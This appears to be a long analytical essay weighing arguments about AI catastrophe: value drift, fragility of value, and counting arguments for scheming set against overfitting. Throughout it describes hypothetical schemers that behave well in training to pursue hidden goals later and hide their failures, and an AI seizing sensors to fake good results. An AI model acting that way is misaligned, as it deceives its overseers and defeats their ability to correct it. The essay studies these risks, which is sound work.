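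Another reply is that a machine's values could differ from ours far more than one human generation's values differ from the next's. Human generations disagree about which gods to worship and which enemies it is acceptable to kill, but none has proposed turning the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware, as a machine might want to do.

Hanson thinks this understates how much people have changed. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases several conversations in which Hanson defended this view. In one, Grace suggested that people's methods and customs have changed a great deal while core values, such as happiness, have stayed much the same. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also gave Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, a list of changes that would upset many of our ancestors: we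 have abandoned their gods, we neglect our family lines, we talk back to our elders, and we put romance before duty to relatives.

Mowshowitz thought that most people from the past would come to approve of the modern world once they understood it. He also said that he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC. This is a significant concession, because a future can then be good by his standards even if its values differ from his in many ways. He attributed this to particular features of biological humans. He may be right, but we have no other kind of culture to check this against, and genetic engineering could eventually change those features in our descendants too.

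Descendants also rarely have both the power and the wish to exterminate their ancestors. Most adults are stronger than their elderly parents and don't attack them. Hanson asks how sure we are that this will continue when values change much faster. We can't learn this from history, because parents and children have always differed by about one generation's worth of change. Peoples who had developed separately for thousands of years differed more, and the weaker side often fared very badly when they met.

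Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it might change faster than human descendants would. He replied that human culture will also change quickly, and that he doesn't see why clock time matters more than the number of events the creatures involved experience. But clock time matters to the people alive during the change. If values drift over ten generations, each generation can raise the next and correct some of its mistakes, but nobody has that chance if the same drift takes a month.

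### Fear of the other

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's view as an argument in three steps. First, people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a worthless future. Second, neither belief is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore a prejudice in favour of one's own group.

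Carlsmith grants that fear of outsiders has a terrible history, but he argues that such fear isn't always prejudice. If you dislike murder and Bob doesn't, you can reasonably worry when Bob gains power. The objection therefore depends on the second step, which Hanson defends in two ways.

Hanson argues that AI systems will resemble us more than pessimists expect, because they will do jobs designed for humans and will have to obey the law. Carlsmith thinks Hanson draws this conclusion too quickly. An employee can fit into a company without sharing its founder's values, and laws that protect humans may not restrain AI systems that hold most of the real power.

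Hanson's other defence is that future humans will resemble us less than we imagine. Carlsmith finds this more interesting, though he suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they had time to reflect. Carlsmith also rejects the argument that we shouldn't force our values on our successors because we are glad the Greeks didn't force theirs on us. His reason is that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. Creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing.

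He asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had left us alone. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, could be persuaded that it was wrong. In that case, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't give this answer, because he says that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection, their example suggests that we will be horrified by our own successors too, and it gives us no reason to be relaxed about them.

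### More control over the future

Someone who fears AI can therefore accept Hanson's parallel. If human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, then human drift is also a serious problem. In that case, Carlsmith concludes, anyone who cares about the future has reason to exert more control over it. That control can leave room for changes people would approve of on reflection, so he doesn't mean fixing today's opinions forever.

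Hanson calls anyone who wants this control a "value totalitarian", someone who sacrifices growth in human abilities to prevent unwanted changes in values, much as a political totalitarian sacrifices economic growth to prevent unwanted political change. He compares such control to extreme brainwashing, which revolts us even though we all teach values to our children.

The comparison with brainwashing is weak when nobody exists yet to be brainwashed. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder towards another button, which creates Bill, who follows moral rules. Sally has lost her chance to exist, but nobody has tampered with her mind. *Problems with Robin Hanson’s Quillette Article On AI* describes a similar case, in which aliens give us a machine that alters eggs and sperm so that our children will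 live only to build pyramids for the sun god Ra. Parents who refuse to use it do nothing wrong. Parents should also refuse a machine that gives children exactly their parents' values, because the children would lose the freedom to change their minds. So people can welcome some changes in values and still reject others.

Carlsmith adds, however, that developers today alter a network that already exists rather than create an AI's mind from scratch with the values they want, so worries about brainwashing are more serious for AI training than for the boulder.

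Hanson's stronger objection concerns power. He says the plan works only if AI with a transparent design arrives early and is efficient. Either every team must also agree to use good values, or the first team to succeed must use them and then stop all the others. Hanson doubts that this is feasible and fears the concentration of power needed even to attempt it, but he concedes that the plan deserves to be among the options.

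In his conversation with Grace, Hanson described what might happen if the plan succeeded. A civilisation that insisted on controlling its descendants could never let them settle other stars, where it would lose control of them. It would stay in the solar system and slowly decay. Hanson prefers expansion, even if the descendants become very strange. Grace asked whether people could delay until they understood values better. According to Lantz, Hanson answered that people in 1960 would have learned little about computers by thinking for twenty years before building any.

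Hanson is right that someone would have to stop the teams that refused to cooperate, which is a drawback of the plan. But a delay of twenty or even a thousand years wouldn't commit anyone to staying at home for a billion years. Hanson also cares where human culture goes. In The Trajectory's interview *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made its civilisations robust.

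### Is everyone else a paperclipper?

One could object to the parallel with descendants because they are far away and may be very strange, but Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) applies the same reasoning to people alive today. If value is fragile, so that a future shaped by slightly wrong values contains almost nothing of worth, we should ask whether other people's values are slightly wrong.

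Carlsmith's best candidate for a general argument that value is fragile is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a bad guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree closely about the options we normally face, but a superintelligence would search a vastly larger range for the option that is best by its own standards. If its values and ours no longer agree about such extreme options, the one it chooses would be no better by our standards than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to us.

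Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take there. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, but both give to charity and oppose cruelty. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

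This argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition or pleasant illusions, either of which Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect happiness, and each might regard a universe full of the other's version as worthless. Taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that a person can't trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves a year from now, because they might read a book or fall in love and want something slightly different.

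Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and neither does Yudkowsky. A defender can say that people share bodies, brains and upbringings, and that most of them would want similar things if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. It is a claim about psychology, so anyone who adds it must also show that AI systems trained on human writing would not converge in the same way. Perhaps people would be satisfied with a modest share of the universe, but then developers might be able to make an AI's desires modest too.

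This parallel is weaker than the one with corporations in one respect, because corporations have a long record and no human has ever redesigned a galaxy. We reject the conclusion because we find it hard to believe that a future planned by a kind and thoughtful neighbour would be as bad as an empty one. Carlsmith agrees that many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. That judgement seems more secure than the claim that any small difference in values is ruinous. If the judgement is correct, the claim is false, and its defenders have to say which differences are ruinous and why AI systems are likely to have them.

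Carlsmith also argues that people have always had different values, and that they live together partly because no one person can impose their idea of a perfect world on the rest. Total power is frightening whether an AI or a person holds it. Dividing power among many AIs doesn't solve the problem by itself, since AIs that value paperclips, staples and thumbtacks might share the universe among themselves and leave no room for us.

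A commenter on the essay applied the objection to this worry too. If we are worse off whenever the world gains powerful agents who don't share our values, then ordinary population growth is bad for us, because each new person reduces everyone else's share of the power. Yet we are probably better off among 8 billion people than we would be among 800 million. The commenter doubts that adding 72 billion AI systems of roughly human ability would be worse for us, unless they were warlike or united against humans. The argument refutes the claim that newcomers with different values always make us worse off, but not Carlsmith's narrower claim that we should expect poor treatment if nearly all power belongs to agents who are completely indifferent to us.

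### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

The defenders who replied to Grace in 2022 about corporations also answered her on values, by distinguishing two senses in which one set of values can be "slightly" different from another.

In the harmless sense, the two sets never differ by much about anything. Let U(s) be the value that humans give to a state of the world s, and V(s) the value that an AI gives to it. Suppose that U and V differ by at most ε (epsilon, a small number) for every possible state. Let h be the state that humans like best and a the state that the AI likes best. Then

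U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(h) − ε ≥ U(h) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the two values of any state are within ε of each other, and the middle step holds because the AI values a at least as much as h. So humans lose at most 2ε if the AI gets its way, however powerful it is. For example, if the two values never differ by more than 3 points on a 100-point scale, and humans rate the best possible future at 90, the AI will choose a future that they rate at 84 or higher.

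The danger arises when two sets of values agree almost perfectly about familiar situations but differ enormously about a few others. Suppose developers reward an AI when their cameras and other sensors show a good result. In ordinary situations, results that look good usually are good. But a sufficiently capable AI could take control of the sensors and make a disaster look perfect. It would then try to bring about a situation that it rates near the top of the scale and we rate near the bottom.

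The defenders think that differences between people are mostly harmless, since everybody would be appalled to learn that the sensors were giving false readings. They expect training to produce dangerous differences between AI systems and people. This distinction is relevant, and it supports their case better than the general claim that value is fragile. But some differences between people are dangerous in the same sense. The two kinds of utilitarian agree about almost every decision they will face, but they may disagree as much as possible about an empty universe, so the bound of 2ε doesn't protect them from each other.

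### Proofs that catastrophe is possible

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how accurate an AI's values have to be to rule out the dangerous kind of error. They imagine researchers who can guarantee that an AI's values pass some test of similarity to human values. They then let the AI grow more powerful until it is almost certain to produce the states it rates highest. They call its values catastrophic if this reduces human value to the lowest level possible.

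Their simplest model has a finite number of states, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states that the AI may value wrongly. If humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic AI can pass if the test permits even one error. In one example, two trains approach two switches at a railway junction. Humans give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning just one, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. An AI that agreed about the first three outcomes but gave the crash a value of 1 would value three of the four outcomes correctly and always crash the trains. Twenty switches have 2^20 settings, or about a million, so an AI could value more than 99.9999% of them correctly and still choose the worst.

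The result is less bleak if humans regard several states as perfect. Suppose there are 100 states and nine of them are perfect. To be catastrophic, an AI must undervalue all nine and also overvalue one of the worst, so it needs at least ten errors. (This assumes that humans give the states at least three different values.)

In the second model, the world varies continuously, as it does if a state consists of the exact positions of many atoms. The test requires the AI's values to be within a chosen distance of human values, except in a small fraction of cases. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic AI can always pass, however small the distance and the fraction. They copy human values and add a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the AI considers it the best. The spike can be thin enough that the test almost never finds it. The 2ε bound doesn't apply, because it requires the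 two sets of values to be close everywhere.

The third model is closest to Yudkowsky's original argument. The AI cares about everything humans care about, but may weigh those things differently. Suppose there are 10 units of resources to divide between two goods, a and b. Humans value the result at 2a + b and the AI values it at a + 2b. Humans would spend everything on a and get a value of 20. The AI would spend everything on b, which humans value at only 10. In the paper's own example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it will serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

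How bad the outcome can be depends on which combinations are possible. The AI will always improve one thing if it can do so without worsening the others, but among the remaining options it may choose the one that humans like least. The worst outcome of all is possible only in unusual cases. The proof doesn't require the agent to be a machine. Two voters who both care about freedom and equality, but weigh them differently, also satisfy its assumptions, so the theorem applies to Carlsmith's human dictators as well as to AI.

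The results also depend on the AI pursuing its goal without limit. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit this pursuit, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose an AI's values are badly wrong about one state in a million, and it chooses at random from the top 1% of states. Even if all of these misjudged states fall in that 1%, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one. An AI that always took the top-rated state might choose one of these states every time.

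Cross and colleagues concede that they have shown only that catastrophic values can pass these tests, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the spike in their second proof as not particularly natural, and expect that most natural sets of values that passed a strict test would suit humans well. Their model leaves out how likely training is to produce each possible set of values, which one would need to know to find the probability of catastrophe. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make odd spikes rare. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make almost any function look likely or unlikely. To make a useful estimate, one would therefore need to specify which functions are simple for the particular training process that developers use.

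## Counting possible AIs: the parallel with overfitting

A counting argument is a simple way to estimate what training will produce: if more of the possible systems have property X than lack it, the system we get will probably have X. Critics have argued that the same reasoning implies that ordinary neural networks should be useless on anything they didn't see in training, which experiments refute.

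A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers usually start with random parameters, run the network on training examples and measure its errors. Gradient descent then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, and repeats this many times. Developers want the network to generalise, which means giving good answers on new examples too. A network that does well on the training examples but badly on new ones has overfitted, like a student who has memorised the answers to old exam papers without learning the subject.

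### More ways to scheme

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines how likely training is to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins, and the AI understands that it is in training. If it isn't scheming, it needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. It could want gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with gold coins, such as round gold objects. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it has reason to collect coins now so that its goals survive training and it can pursue them later.

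According to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, training will probably select a schemer, because most of the possible AIs that would earn a high reward are schemers. He doesn't rely on this version, since training might favour one kind of AI over another. Similarly, a city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a diner may still choose a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up as a schemer and still earn a high reward, so unless we have reason to think that training won't select one, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled", but something like it accounts for much of his concern about scheming.

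Both versions assume that scheming would serve the AI's goals, which isn't certain. Carlsmith imagines someone who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. By the end, they may care more about bricks than about the charity. Training might likewise change an AI's goals even if the AI was playing along to protect them.

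### The same count for memorisers

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rewrite the counting argument for schemers so that it is about networks that overfit. In their version, a network has to compute a fairly specific function (a rule that assigns an output to every input) to generalise, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. More of the possible networks therefore overfit than generalise, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits. Their hazy version is that a network could overfit in many ways and still do well in training, so we should take the possibility of overfitting seriously.

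Many researchers once accepted this conclusion. A popular 2006 textbook discusses fitting a curve to a set of points. Infinitely many complicated curves pass through every point, and almost all of them predict the next point very badly. Before the rise of deep learning, researchers commonly assumed that any model with more parameters than training examples would overfit for the same reason.

Suppose, for example, that a network has to add two numbers, each of which is 0 or 1. There are four possible problems and three possible answers, so there are 3^4 = 81 functions that assign an answer to every problem. If the network learns the right answers to two of the problems, nine of these functions still match what it has learned, and only one of the nine is addition.

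Belrose and Pope do the same calculation for an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add four-digit numbers, using just 992 problems. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, a number with more than 430 million digits. Of the functions that get all 992 training problems right, only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 would also get at least half of the other problems right. The networks did generalise to new problems, whereas picking one of these functions at random would practically never produce one that could add.

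Counting functions also wrongly implies that wider networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more functions and most of those fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, as long as developers adjust the training settings to the width.

### Networks that fail on purpose

Neural networks generalise even though they can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) showed this by deliberately producing networks that fail. In one task, a network had to separate points of two colours arranged in a spiral. The researchers trained one network normally and others on the same points plus a second set, for which they rewarded wrong answers. These other networks classified the original training points almost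 perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, compared with 98.5% for the normally trained network and 50% for guessing. The researchers could find bad solutions close to every stage of normal training, so gradient descent had passed many of them on its way to a good one.

They found the same thing with photographs of house numbers. A normal network and a spoiled one both got every training photograph right, but on new photographs the normal one scored 97.1% and the spoiled one 28.2%.

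Huang and colleagues explain this by how much room each kind of solution takes up. Each possible setting of the parameters can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A good solution usually lies in a wide region where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the answers. The region around a bad solution is narrower, because the network's boundaries pass very close to the training points, which makes the solution more fragile. With so many dimensions, a slight difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. If one region is 10% wider than another in each of 270,000 directions, its volume is more than 10^11,000 times as large. For the house numbers, the researchers estimated that the regions around good solutions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around bad ones, so training would almost never reach a bad one by accident.

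*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same pattern for handwritten digits and small photographs. Adding even a few mislabelled examples, about 3% of the original training set, led to solutions with noticeably less volume.

Whether a model overfits also depends on its type. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network and a simpler linear model, each with a little under 300,000 parameters, on 50,000 small photographs. Both learned the training photographs perfectly, but the neural network got 92% of new ones right and the linear model only 49%. So some models with many parameters do overfit badly, and we can't work out which ones by counting the functions that fit the data.

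### Equal chances of what?

Belrose and Pope think that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The rule works for dice, but only because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to come up. If we applied the rule to every position in which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners quite often. If we divided the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", we would give any event a 50% chance.

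The post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Suppose a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line is drawn from one side of the circle to the other. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if you join two random points on the circle, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which to use. Similarly, someone who counts possible AIs can count goals, functions, programs or parameter settings, and may get very different answers.

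A commenter replied that the choice hardly matters for AI, because friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any set of possibilities unless someone deliberately gave them extra weight. The post's author answered with another parallel argument. Of all the organisms that possible DNA could produce with at least the intelligence of a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would have legs, and most would be little more than blobs of brain. By the commenter's reasoning, we should therefore be amazed that intelligent animals have legs.

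This refutes the step from "rare among the possibilities" to "unlikely to happen". But friendliness may not be like legs. Natural selection can favour legs directly because they help an animal survive, whereas training can affect an AI's goals only through its behaviour. The author claims that nobody knows how hard friendliness is to select for, not that it is easy, and still thinks counting provides some evidence.

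Rejecting the principle of indifference altogether also creates a problem. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to think that any particular resident has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer. Carlsmith used this example to ask Belrose and Pope what rule they would use instead. Without an answer, it is hard to tell whether a better rule would also give us reason not to put much weight on scheming.

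### Does an AI have a goal to count?

A defender could say that it makes sense to count goals but not functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to the most fundamental facts, the ones that explain the rest. Suppose an AI stored its goal in something like a slot, and a separate planning system pursued whatever goal was there. The goal would then explain the AI's behaviour, so we might treat all goals as equally likely without treating all behaviours that way. The counting argument for overfitting would then fail without undermining the one for scheming.

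Belrose and Pope instead think that an AI learns many habits suited to different situations, and that people then describe some of the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. A planning system that could serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that was useless for its current goal.

Belrose and Pope add that even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it flexibly. Their example is hospital software that asks a language model for many plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick an absurd one that exploits a flaw in the estimate, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They see no reason to think it would pick a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.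 This prediction is reasonable for software that only ranks plans, but it is less reassuring for an AI that has learned to make its own.

Carlsmith replied that goals do explain some human behaviour. People buy tickets to New York because they want to go there and know that a ticket will help. He argued that an AI that planned as strategically as people do would have goals in a strong enough sense to scheme. One of the two critics later said they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems would have goals. They had included this argument for readers who still accepted some form of the principle of indifference.

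Belrose and Pope also discuss whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour one aim over the other, since both are equally useful where most black dots are flies. Belrose and Pope think there is no hidden fact about what the frog really wants. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

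But the two descriptions lead to different predictions about a frog surrounded by black dots that aren't flies. Concern about AI is largely concern about such unfamiliar situations. Humans are already in one. Natural selection favours having children, but the average woman in South Korea now has fewer than one child.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A reader discussing Belrose and Pope's essay raised an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that tested a similar ambiguity. Langosco's team trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in only a couple of percent of the training levels solved the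 problem.

Both sides can find support in this result. The agent learned a goal that nobody intended, although it had done well in training. But if training picked at random from the rules that fitted the original levels, the agent would probably have learned something much stranger than "go right". Even with the coin moved in a few levels, astronomically many wrong rules still fitted, yet the agent learned the right one. Training usually seems to find fairly simple rules, so developers need to ask which simple wrong rules their examples fail to exclude.

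Another commenter pointed out that a capable schemer would be harder to correct. The coin agent made a visible mistake when the coin moved, so training on the new levels could correct it. A schemer would fetch the coin wherever its developers put it, leaving no mistake for training to correct. The coin agent's failure shows that training can produce unintended goals, but the agent was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment provides little evidence about scheming.

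### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted parameter settings. Gradient descent searches through parameter settings, and many different settings can compute the same function. Hubinger's example is a set of points in a straight line. Only one straight line passes through them, but many programs can draw it, because a short program leaves room for extra code that does nothing.

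Suppose that every program is 100 binary digits long. If it takes 20 digits to describe the line, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs draw the line. If it takes 70 digits to memorise the points one by one, only 30 are free, so 2^30 programs memorise the points. The programs that draw the line outnumber those that memorise by 2^50 to 1, or about a million billion to one. So if we count programs, we should expect generalisation, which is what happens. The parallel argument therefore has a false premise, and its failure doesn't count against the argument about scheming.

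But defenders still have to show that schemers are more common when we count this way. In an earlier talk, Hubinger compared three kinds of AI to three kinds of Christian. One, like Christ, wants exactly what God wants. Another, like Martin Luther, looks up what God wants in the Bible. The third, like Blaise Pascal, obeys to avoid punishment, and may care about anything at all. Hubinger argued that there is essentially one way to be the first, several ways to be the second, and a huge number of ways to be the third. This looks like a count of goals. It can't be a count of parameter settings, because a vast number of settings would produce even the first kind.

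Turner criticised the counting argument in a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. Turner thinks a better argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, and that anyone who could do this for future systems could probably also make basic discoveries about why networks generalise. Until someone makes that estimate, Turner thinks the counting argument provides almost no evidence. Turner co-wrote the two papers on power-seeking and describes them as irrelevant counting arguments too.

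The memo's conclusion covers only systems that developers train to predict text and then adjust lightly using human feedback. Turner doesn't extend it to systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, which are now common. He lists people turning AI systems into agents among the real dangers. Hubinger conceded that he had no airtight mathematical argument for scheming and was more hopeful about settling the question by experiment.

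Some people argue that training favours schemers because they can have simpler goals. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is probably tiny. An AI that understands its training already has a concept of the intended goal, so it needs only something like a label pointing to it. If the AI has 2^50 concepts, a label of 50 binary digits can identify any of them. With one parameter per digit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters in a network that might have a trillion. A schemer would also have to do extra work, such as checking whether it could safely stop pretending. Carlsmith's best guess is that a direct comparison favours systems that don't scheme.

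He therefore thinks schemers are most likely to arise when an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal early in training and starts playing along with training to protect it, and further training then fails to remove the goal. Counting arguments leave out the order in which training builds a system, so refuting them doesn't rule this out.

### How much does the success of deep learning show?

Carlsmith agrees that his hazy argument would once have led people to take overfitting seriously, and thinks this would have been reasonable before the evidence came in. To explain why he still worries about scheming, he returns to the example of Bob. Bob's city now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob went golfing one day, although there are more cinemas. Carlsmith doubts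 that this should greatly change our guess about where Bob had dinner.

The analogy makes the evidence from deep learning look weaker than it is. Predicting Bob's behaviour from the numbers has failed only once, whereas researchers have trained networks that generalise on images, speech, text and much else. If the prediction had failed on a hundred outings, we would stop using the numbers to predict what Bob does.

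Carlsmith's better reply is that we need to know what training favours. Researchers check for overfitting by testing a network on examples they kept out of training. A schemer would do well on these examples, because it would still have reason to please its developers. The success of deep learning therefore shows that training can produce good behaviour on new examples, but this behaviour may come from either honest systems or schemers. Perhaps training favours systems that act the same way during and after training, but in one sense a schemer does this too, since it pursues its own goal throughout.

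Belrose and Pope suggest, more specifically, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must suddenly change its behaviour when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also say that scheming requires chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard for networks to implement. Language models can now follow long chains of reasoning, so the second point looks weak. The first might be important, but they give it only a couple of sentences. These points do not justify their estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Someone can reject every counting argument and still think the chance is much higher.

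Another reader replied that people had to discover how to avoid overfitting. Early attempts to train networks probably often went wrong, so anyone who predicted overfitting at the time had a point. Developers may also have to discover how to prevent scheming, and may fail at first. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) partly supports this reply. In its experiments, gradient descent reaches solutions that generalise badly when it starts from specially constructed parameters, so good results depend partly on how people set up training. But Huang and colleagues trained one network with thirteen methods, including two that didn't use gradients, and it always generalised far better than their linear model. Networks don't seem to need one carefully chosen method to avoid overfitting.

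The reply is stronger when it concerns how researchers learn from failure. When a network fails on new examples, researchers can collect more varied data and try again. One of the essay's critics thought this explains much of why networks seem to generalise as people want. Researchers have learned to predict what networks will do, and they correct the training when their predictions are wrong. But a successful schemer would hide its failure, and if it then did something catastrophic, its developers might not get another try.

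### Proteins and possible minds

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, extends the objection from scheming to the wider case for catastrophe, and compares that case with a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein and estimate that perhaps only one in 10^77 or one in 10^150 would work. They conclude that working proteins couldn't have arisen by chance. Gyges says this is like arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

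The creationists overlook two facts. First, mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the useful ones, so evolution can build a protein in many small steps. Second, working proteins tend to resemble each other. The ones that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so getting one from the other is fairly easy. Gyges argues that developers, similarly, don't pick an AI at random from all possible minds. They train it on human writing, and each new system resembles earlier ones that they can study.

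Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, accepts this reasoning about people but not about AI. Yudkowsky would prefer that humanity enhance human intelligence, possibly through genetic engineering, before returning to AI. That plan makes sense only if small changes to human minds will probably produce other minds with decent values.

Whether the comparison with creationism is fair depends on how people use the orthogonality thesis. The number of possible minds is relevant if the thesis is only that a dangerous mind is possible, but Gyges finds passages that go further. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with randomly generated goals wouldn't do anything we would consider worthwhile. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mature AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Gyges believes such confidence can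 come only from imagining a random draw from a vast space, and that defenders retreat to the claim about possibility when challenged.

The 2013 passage supports Gyges, because a prediction about random goals matters only if training resembles a random choice. The book is harder to classify, because Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction of unintended goals on a separate claim about gradient descent. But on their website, their short answer to why an AI would want something its makers didn't intend is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." This is also a counting argument, but only over the goals that fit the training data.

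A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that this answer proves too much, because it would also imply that developers can't train a network to recognise images or produce speech. Language models taught to follow instructions with English examples even follow instructions in other languages. A defender replied that nobody should treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but thought that unwanted results would still greatly outweigh wanted ones when properly weighted. That may be so, but the weights have to come from knowledge of how training works, not from counting.

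The comparison with creationism also leaves out part of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Creationists deny that natural selection can produce working organisms, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce systems that work extremely well, and doubt only that those systems will have the intended goals. Gyges can answer that an AI trained on human writing will learn a great deal about human values. But an AI could understand those values without sharing them, like the imagined mind that passes an ethics exam and goes on making titanium cubes.

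## Present-day AI systems

Corporations, human beings and small neural networks all differ from advanced AI, so defenders of the abstract arguments can look for a relevant difference. The most recent version of the objection uses the AI systems people already have, which are much closer to advanced AI. If the arguments held for any capable system with goals, today's language models should already have strange goals and try to gain power. These models can plan, write software and work for many hours without help, but they mostly do what people ask.

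### The colleague with the cookies

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) direct this objection at Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded the company Mechanize and write that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and often give it new tools. They think the book's theory most naturally predicts that AI would plot to kill everyone in such situations, yet people rarely, if ever, catch one doing so.

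Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendly behaviour reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it until it behaved that way. They argue that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of them would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them as far as it could.

Barnett and colleagues reply with a parallel argument. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. Many goals could lead someone to share cookies, and one could say that most of them aren't generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, nobody takes the possibility of poisoning seriously.

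The parallel with a colleague who brings cookies is a good answer to anyone who treats a long list of possible motives as grounds for suspicion. But we trust the colleague partly because we know people rarely poison each other, and nobody has comparable experience with AI. Developers also reward AI systems for being friendly, which makes their friendliness poor evidence of good motives, though it still isn't evidence of bad ones.

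The essay also disputes the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can shape an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so Barnett and colleagues think it is more like learning in a brain. Children who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. This is a good reason to expect training to shape an AI's motives more closely than evolution shaped ours. But people can also learn a rule and then get around it. Medieval merchants who grew up with a ban on interest devised contracts that earned much the same profit under another name.

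### Does a model have one goal?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticised the abstract argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He describes it as the claim that a model trained on many kinds of task, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs, will learn to seek power because gaining power helps with all of them. The model will then seek power in the real world, at humanity's expense.

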